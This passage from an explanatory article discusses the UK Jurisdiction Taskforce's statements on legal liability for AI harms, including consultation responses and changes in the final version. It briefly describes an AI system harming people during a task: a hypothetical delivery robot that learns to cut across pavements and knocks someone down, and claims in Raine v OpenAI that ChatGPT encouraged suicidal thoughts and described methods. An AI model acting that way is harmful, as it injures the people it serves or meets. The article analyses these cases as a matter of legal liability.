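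The analogy with *Fairchild* is imperfect, because in that case somebody's negligent exposure had clearly caused the disease and the only doubt was whose. Even a carefully built application misses some tumours, so the patient may be unable to show that anyone's negligence was to blame. In a passage that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers quotes, the draft statement says it "remains to be seen" whether courts will relax the rules for AI, and whether they will need to.

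A defendant can also argue that a later event broke the chain of causation between its breach and the harm. Such events are usually natural disasters or the acts of other people, and the draft statement acknowledged that an AI system's behaviour fits neither category neatly. A developer might argue that the real cause was behaviour its system learned after release, rather than careless programming. The draft statement said this argument was possible but that courts would probably be slow to accept it, partly because policy favours making somebody pay.

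*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the final version compares AI with a child. Courts do not usually treat a child's actions as breaking the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately. On that reasoning, an adult who carelessly leaves a child with matches cannot escape liability for the fire by blaming the child.

The draft statement was more reassuring for developers about deliberate misuse by others. It said that a supplier is not liable merely because it knows someone could misuse a general-purpose system. A developer might be liable for "creating a source of danger" if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that the model was capable of certain types of harm. The draft said such cases were likely to be rare.

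### Professionals and their clients

The draft statement was firmest about professionals. If a professional uses AI negligently and causes loss, "the professional can expect to be held liable". A solicitor or accountant normally has a contract with the client that requires reasonable skill and care, and the draft statement treated AI like any other tool.

The draft statement said that a professional would probably be in breach for using a new system without investigating it first, failing to oversee its output, or putting confidential information into a system that was not secure. It also said that a professional should understand the system well enough to explain it to a client in broad terms. Commentators differ on how firmly the draft required disclosure. CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that failing to tell a client about the use of AI would often be a breach in itself, whereas HSF Kramer's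 summary says only that transparency "may well be important".

The draft was less definite about how much checking is enough. It acknowledged that professionals may struggle to test or monitor a system whose outputs they cannot predict or explain. It said that courts would in some cases limit what they expect of the professional, and in others decide that the professional should not have used AI at all. It said little about how to choose between these opposite responses, except that it depends on the context. Professional guidance may not settle the question either, since the draft described it as "somewhat high level".

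### Defective products

Two of the draft's examples show the difference between negligence and strict liability. In one, a company skips real-world testing of a factory robot, and a wheelchair user is hurt because the robot's AI fails to recognise them. According to the draft, the company would probably be negligent. If the company had tested the robot thoroughly and still had no reason to expect the problem, a negligence claim might well have failed.

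In the other example, a fridge catches fire and burns down a house. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the owner has to prove that the fridge was defective, meaning less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. It makes no difference whether the fault was in the fridge's AI system or in a capacitor, and the owner does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The robot is a physical product too, so the wheelchair user could probably also bring this kind of claim against its manufacturer.

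The Act covers only death, personal injury and some property damage, and manufacturers have certain defences. More importantly for AI, the draft statement said the Act does not cover pure software, such as an application that runs in the cloud. The patient with the missed tumour would therefore have to prove that the application's developer was negligent. If a manufacturer had built the same software into a scanner, the patient might have been able to claim without proving fault.

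That distinction is hard to defend on principle. Robolawyer reports that the panel at the January event mentioned a recent judgment in which the judge thought it should not matter whether software came on a CD or over the cloud. But the draft statement described the law as it stood, and the Law Commission was already reviewing the Act, with a consultation planned for the second half of 2026.

### False statements by chatbots

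The draft was more tentative about chatbots. A claim for negligent misstatement generally requires a statement made by or on behalf of a legal person, and no English court had decided whether a chatbot's words can meet that requirement. The draft cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada was held liable for false information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares. It said an English court would be more likely to attribute a chatbot's statement to a business if the business had scripted the answers or presented the chatbot as its authorised representative.

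The claimant would also have to show that the defendant had assumed responsibility for the information and that it was reasonable to rely on it. That favours the developers of general-purpose chatbots, who usually do not know what any particular user plans to do with an answer. The developer of a bespoke product for, say, pension advice is much more exposed to liability. Courts would also consider how the developer had marketed the chatbot and what the user had typed into it.

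If the false statement damages someone's reputation, the claim is in defamation, and the claimant must prove serious harm. CMS notes that this may be difficult if the chatbot is well known for making things up, because fewer people will believe it. But a defendant may be unable to plead honest opinion or public interest if no human reviewed the output. The drafters were unsure whether the creator of an autonomous system is a primary publisher of its output or only a secondary publisher, which has statutory protection. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version dropped this approach.

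## What respondents said and what the final statement changed

The UKJT published the final statement on 7 July 2026. The text had grown from about 90 pages to 130, but the main conclusions stayed the same. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*, a notice from the chambers of one of the drafters, reports that responses to the consultation influenced the final statement but does not identify any of them.

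The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce does not appear to have published a list or summary of the responses to its AI consultation. Its page for the final statement names the drafters and the experts they consulted, but no respondents. For an earlier consultation in 2019, it reported how many people responded and what most of them thought. Readers can compare the two versions of the AI statement to see what changed, but they usually can't tell why.

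### The responses in public

The only full response that seems to be public is from the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL). Bird & Bird had planned to respond but does not appear to have published its comments. No insurer, medical defence organisation, AI company or consumer group appears to have published a response either. The public record therefore comes almost entirely from lawyers who act for injured people, and the companies they would sue may have told the UKJT something different.

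The Law Society, which represents solicitors, gave its view in March, after the consultation had closed. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told the Law Gazette that "it needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm". He also wanted clearer guidance on how professional standards change when practitioners use AI, and on the risks of using it in the justice system.

### Proving what the AI did

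APIL welcomed the draft but thought it underestimated the difficulty of proving causation, particularly where AI causes harm without any obvious human fault, such as through biased training data or decisions that nobody could have predicted. The draft had left open whether courts would relax the usual rules. APIL argued that while this remains uncertain, a law firm that accepts such a case takes a very large risk, so the injured person may not find a lawyer. Personal injury firms in England commonly work on a no-win, no-fee basis, so the firm loses money if the claim fails.

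The final statement responds to the general problem of causation, if not necessarily to APIL, by adding a principle called material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that it applies when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Suppose three factories carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and any two discharges are enough to kill the fish. The fish would have died even without any one factory's waste, so all three would escape liability under the "but for" test. Under the material contribution principle, a court can hold each of them liable.

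Courts have mostly used the principle in cases of industrial disease and clinical negligence. The drafters noted that the Supreme Court had recently endorsed it more generally, and saw "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes their example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, whose equal discharges together push a river's pollution over a threshold. Using only two plants makes the example awkward, because if both discharges were needed to cross the threshold, each already meets the ordinary "but for" test.

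This meets APIL's request only in part. The principle helps claimants who can show that several parties were careless and that each added to the harm, but not those who can't show that anybody's carelessness affected what the AI did. Mills & Reeve reports that the drafters still regard the difficulty as no more severe than in cases without AI, a view APIL had disputed. APIL had also asked for "clear judicial direction", which only judges can give.

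### AI that learns after its release

The draft doubted that behaviour an AI system learns for itself can break the chain of causation. APIL warned that if courts decided it can, nobody would be liable for harm caused by that behaviour, leaving a "justice gap". It wanted the statement to flag the need for an oversight mechanism in case that happened.

On the legal point, APIL got most of what it wanted. According to the final version, as quoted by the law firm Freshfields in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". If a delivery robot learns to save time by cutting across pavements and knocks someone down, it should not matter that nobody programmed the shortcut, provided the developer could have foreseen such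 behaviour.

The exception covers some of the cases that worried APIL most, since it had asked specifically about unpredictable decisions. The problem may grow as people delegate more to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to A&O Shearman, the drafters accept that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further. None of the detailed commentaries on the final version mentions an oversight mechanism, so the drafters probably did not adopt that request. Recommending one would have come close to proposing a reform, which they had ruled out.

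### The fridge and the self-driving car

APIL called the draft's treatment of AI and product liability misleading, and thought claims like the one over the burning fridge would be much harder than the draft suggested. It worried that a well-funded manufacturer might show that the fault lay in an AI chip, leaving the owner to pursue a chip maker abroad or an uninsured importer. This worry looks overstated, because the manufacturer of a finished product is also liable for defective components under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

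APIL's questions about software updates are harder to answer. Suppose the fridge was safe when the owner bought it, then downloaded an update and overheated. The Act gives a manufacturer a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The owner has the burnt fridge but probably not the software, so may be unable to find the defect, especially before starting a claim. The right to sue expires ten years after the product goes into circulation, and APIL asked whether an update restarts that clock. It also asked whether an update could change a product so much that the original producer is no longer responsible, and whether a consumer who downloads an update from abroad becomes its importer.

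The commentaries on the final version report no answers to any of this, but they do report that the drafters still think the Act excludes pure software.

APIL also pointed out that the draft did not mention the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. Under this Act, the insurer has to pay when a government-listed self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, without the victim having to prove negligence. According to APIL, the government has not listed any vehicles, although cars that largely steer themselves under a driver's supervision are already on UK roads. It wanted the Act to cover those cars as well. That was a call for reform, but its request that the UKJT explain how the existing Act fits into the law was within the project's scope, since one of the consultation's questions was whether anyone can be liable without fault. The main commentaries do not mention the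 Act either, so the request for an explanation probably failed too.

### When not using AI is negligent

APIL thought the draft oversimplified with its example of a radiologist who is negligent for not using AI. It said that a new tool becomes part of the standard expected of doctors gradually, through large studies, clinical guidelines and recommendations from bodies such as the medical royal colleges, and that failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent. APIL's members would gain from a wider duty because their clients would have more claims, so its caution carries some weight.

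The final version keeps the radiologist example. Mills & Reeve lists two others: an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud across a very large number of similar transactions, and a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. Under the final statement, the standard depends on what competent members of the profession do, and Whittaker adds that expert evidence and professional guidance help to establish it. This covers APIL's general point, but no one reports that the radiologist example itself now explains how much research and acceptance a tool would need.

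A&O Shearman questions the idea for a different reason. If several tools can do a job properly, the professional would normally use their own judgement to choose between them. The radiologist's choice could decide whether a patient lives, but in some of the other examples the choice would affect the outcome much less.

Goldsmith, a member of the Law Society's Council writing in a personal capacity, objected to the condition that the radiologist's system could be bought "at reasonable cost". He called the statement "marvellous" but "context-free", because the price doesn't reflect the wider harms of AI. He listed environmental damage, harm to mental health, dependence on foreign technology and the loss of skills among young lawyers whose work AI takes over. He wanted an urgent discussion of whether solicitors should be able to refuse to use AI on public-interest grounds.

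Most of these concerns fall outside the scope of a document about who must pay compensation. The concern about skills is more relevant, because the drafters expect experienced people to check AI output, and those people must first learn the work. There is already some room to refuse AI. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that a client may prefer to give up its benefits to avoid its risks, as long as the professional has explained the options competently. That protects a solicitor whose client agrees, but not one who refuses on principle against the client's wishes.

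### Chatbots and self-harm

The draft's discussion of chatbots was mainly about people who rely on false information. APIL asked who would be liable if a chatbot designed to support mental health encouraged someone to harm themselves or others.

The final statement appears to answer much of this. Vos said in August that app developers "may well be liable" if they market chatbot friends to teenagers without taking enough care over how the bots respond on subjects such as self-harm. The drafters think developers of the underlying models may owe a duty where foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm, a view Mandagere connects with *Raine v OpenAI*, a California case. The claimants say that ChatGPT encouraged a young man's suicidal thoughts and told him about methods. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. An English court would have to decide whether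 such safeguards amounted to reasonable care. APIL's question about harm to other people still seems unanswered.

The UKJT apparently did not act on APIL's remaining requests. APIL wanted guidance on data protection, which the UKJT had excluded, and specially trained judges, which the UKJT could not provide. It also asked how courts should treat people without lawyers who bring hopeless claims because AI has misled them, and then have to pay the other side's costs. Vos is more positive about people who use AI to represent themselves, and said his colleagues had found many of their AI-generated documents better than what people used to write for themselves.

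### Additions that APIL had not requested

A non-delegable duty stays with the person who owes it even when someone else does the work. The final statement's example is an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, although it can seek a contribution from the developer under the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*. This is probably the most valuable addition for injured patients, who can sue the hospital that treated them instead of a software company they have never dealt with.

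How much it helps depends on what the patient has to prove. A&O Shearman says the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if the trust itself took all reasonable steps. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) to explain that the person who owes the duty is liable for the *negligence* of whoever performs it. On that reading, the patient still has to show that the developer was careless.

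**Contributory negligence** reduces a claimant's damages if their own fault contributed to the harm. In the drafters' example, reported by Mishcon de Reya, someone follows a driving route planned by AI, knowing that it is seriously hazardous and that a safer one exists. If a court thought the driver was a quarter responsible, it might cut a £100,000 award to £75,000. Contributory negligence can never remove liability altogether. It is more likely to affect businesses than people using AI privately, for example when a business ignores a supplier's warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear.

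Mishcon de Reya calls the change on defamation perhaps the most significant. The draft divided publishers into primary and secondary, which suited AI poorly because the division depends on who created the words and who merely passed them on. Under the final version, the question is whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A person is more likely to have done so if they checked the output beforehand, or deployed the AI to publish to the public in the course of business.

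This approach is easy to apply to a news site that publishes AI-written articles, but harder to apply to a foundation model developer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that a developer that only licensed its model might still count as a publisher if it has enough practical ability to stop further publication. It is also unclear which defences would be available. The defence for website operators, for example, assumes that a person posted the statement and that the operator can contact them.

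Under the new approach, a business that checks an AI output is more likely to be its publisher, but Whittaker says that several common defences are unavailable if no human reviewed the output. A company that already publishes AI content commercially is likely to be a publisher whether or not it checks, so checking is safer.

### The dispute over liability gaps

At the launch, Lavy said the consultation had attracted questions about "liability gaps". According to the Law Gazette, he described two: harm that happens even though using the AI was reasonable, and harm whose cause nobody can prove.

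He argued more broadly that somebody has always decided to use the AI, and that this decision, or sometimes a decision not to use it, usually causes the harm. That is a good reply to the fear that only the machine will be to blame, but it does not help a person injured after everyone made reasonable decisions. The final statement acknowledges that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss unless a contract or strict liability applies.

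English law therefore has an answer for harm without fault, but people disagree about whether it is a good one. Lavy said the drafters had "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". Whittaker, who advised them, writes that excluding software from strict liability leaves a gap that may need legislation. Yet in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, a note from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026) read the taskforce's statement as concluding that reform is not necessary.

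Lavy conceded that certainty about causation might have to wait for court decisions, but called the uncertainty more theoretical than real. He said courts had found ways round similar problems before, as they had for workers with mesothelioma.

That history also supports APIL's concern about cost and risk. The claimants in *Fairchild*, the leading mesothelioma case, lost in the Court of Appeal before the House of Lords created an exception for them. Someone had to fund the case through three courts without knowing whether it would succeed. A claimant harmed by AI may also need experts to examine the training data or rerun the system, which for a modest injury could cost more than the damages. A judge may eventually draw conclusions against a company that kept poor records, but a law firm has to decide long before then whether to take the case.

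Lavy is probably right that a senior court would try to find a solution for a deserving claimant. But APIL argues that many claimants would never reach such a court, and the final statement does little to change this. Group claims could spread the cost. APIL had asked how the existing procedural rules would apply to them, but the commentaries mention no guidance on that either.

### Other reactions

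The Law Society's vice president, Brett Dixon, welcomed the final statement, telling the Law Gazette that it gave professionals "much needed clarity" about when they could be liable for using AI or failing to use it. In his reported comments, he did not mention Jeffery's call in March to make proof easier.

A&O Shearman was less comfortable with the treatment of deliberate misuse. The draft statement compares the developer of a general-purpose AI system with a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers may commit violent crimes but is not generally liable for them. The firm doubts that the comparison holds for models that could greatly increase the threat of cyberattacks. It cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty of care after selling a ship that it knew would probably be broken up in dangerous conditions in Bangladesh.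 Even so, the firm expects successful claims of this kind against AI developers to be very rare.

In Sydney on 18 August, Vos said the statement answered three questions "in the simplest possible terms": when developers and others in the supply chain are liable, when users are, and when professionals are liable for *not* using AI. He contrasted this with the United States, where courts disagree about whether the constitutional protection of free speech shields AI producers from claims. His description fits some parts of the statement better than others. A business whose chatbot gives consumers false information now has a fairly plain warning that it is likely to be liable for the harm, but a foundation model developer learns mainly that its liability will depend on which uses it could have foreseen.

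Parliamentary committees continued to treat liability as a problem. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights listed uncertain legal liability among the weaknesses of existing protections. Two months later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety and security.
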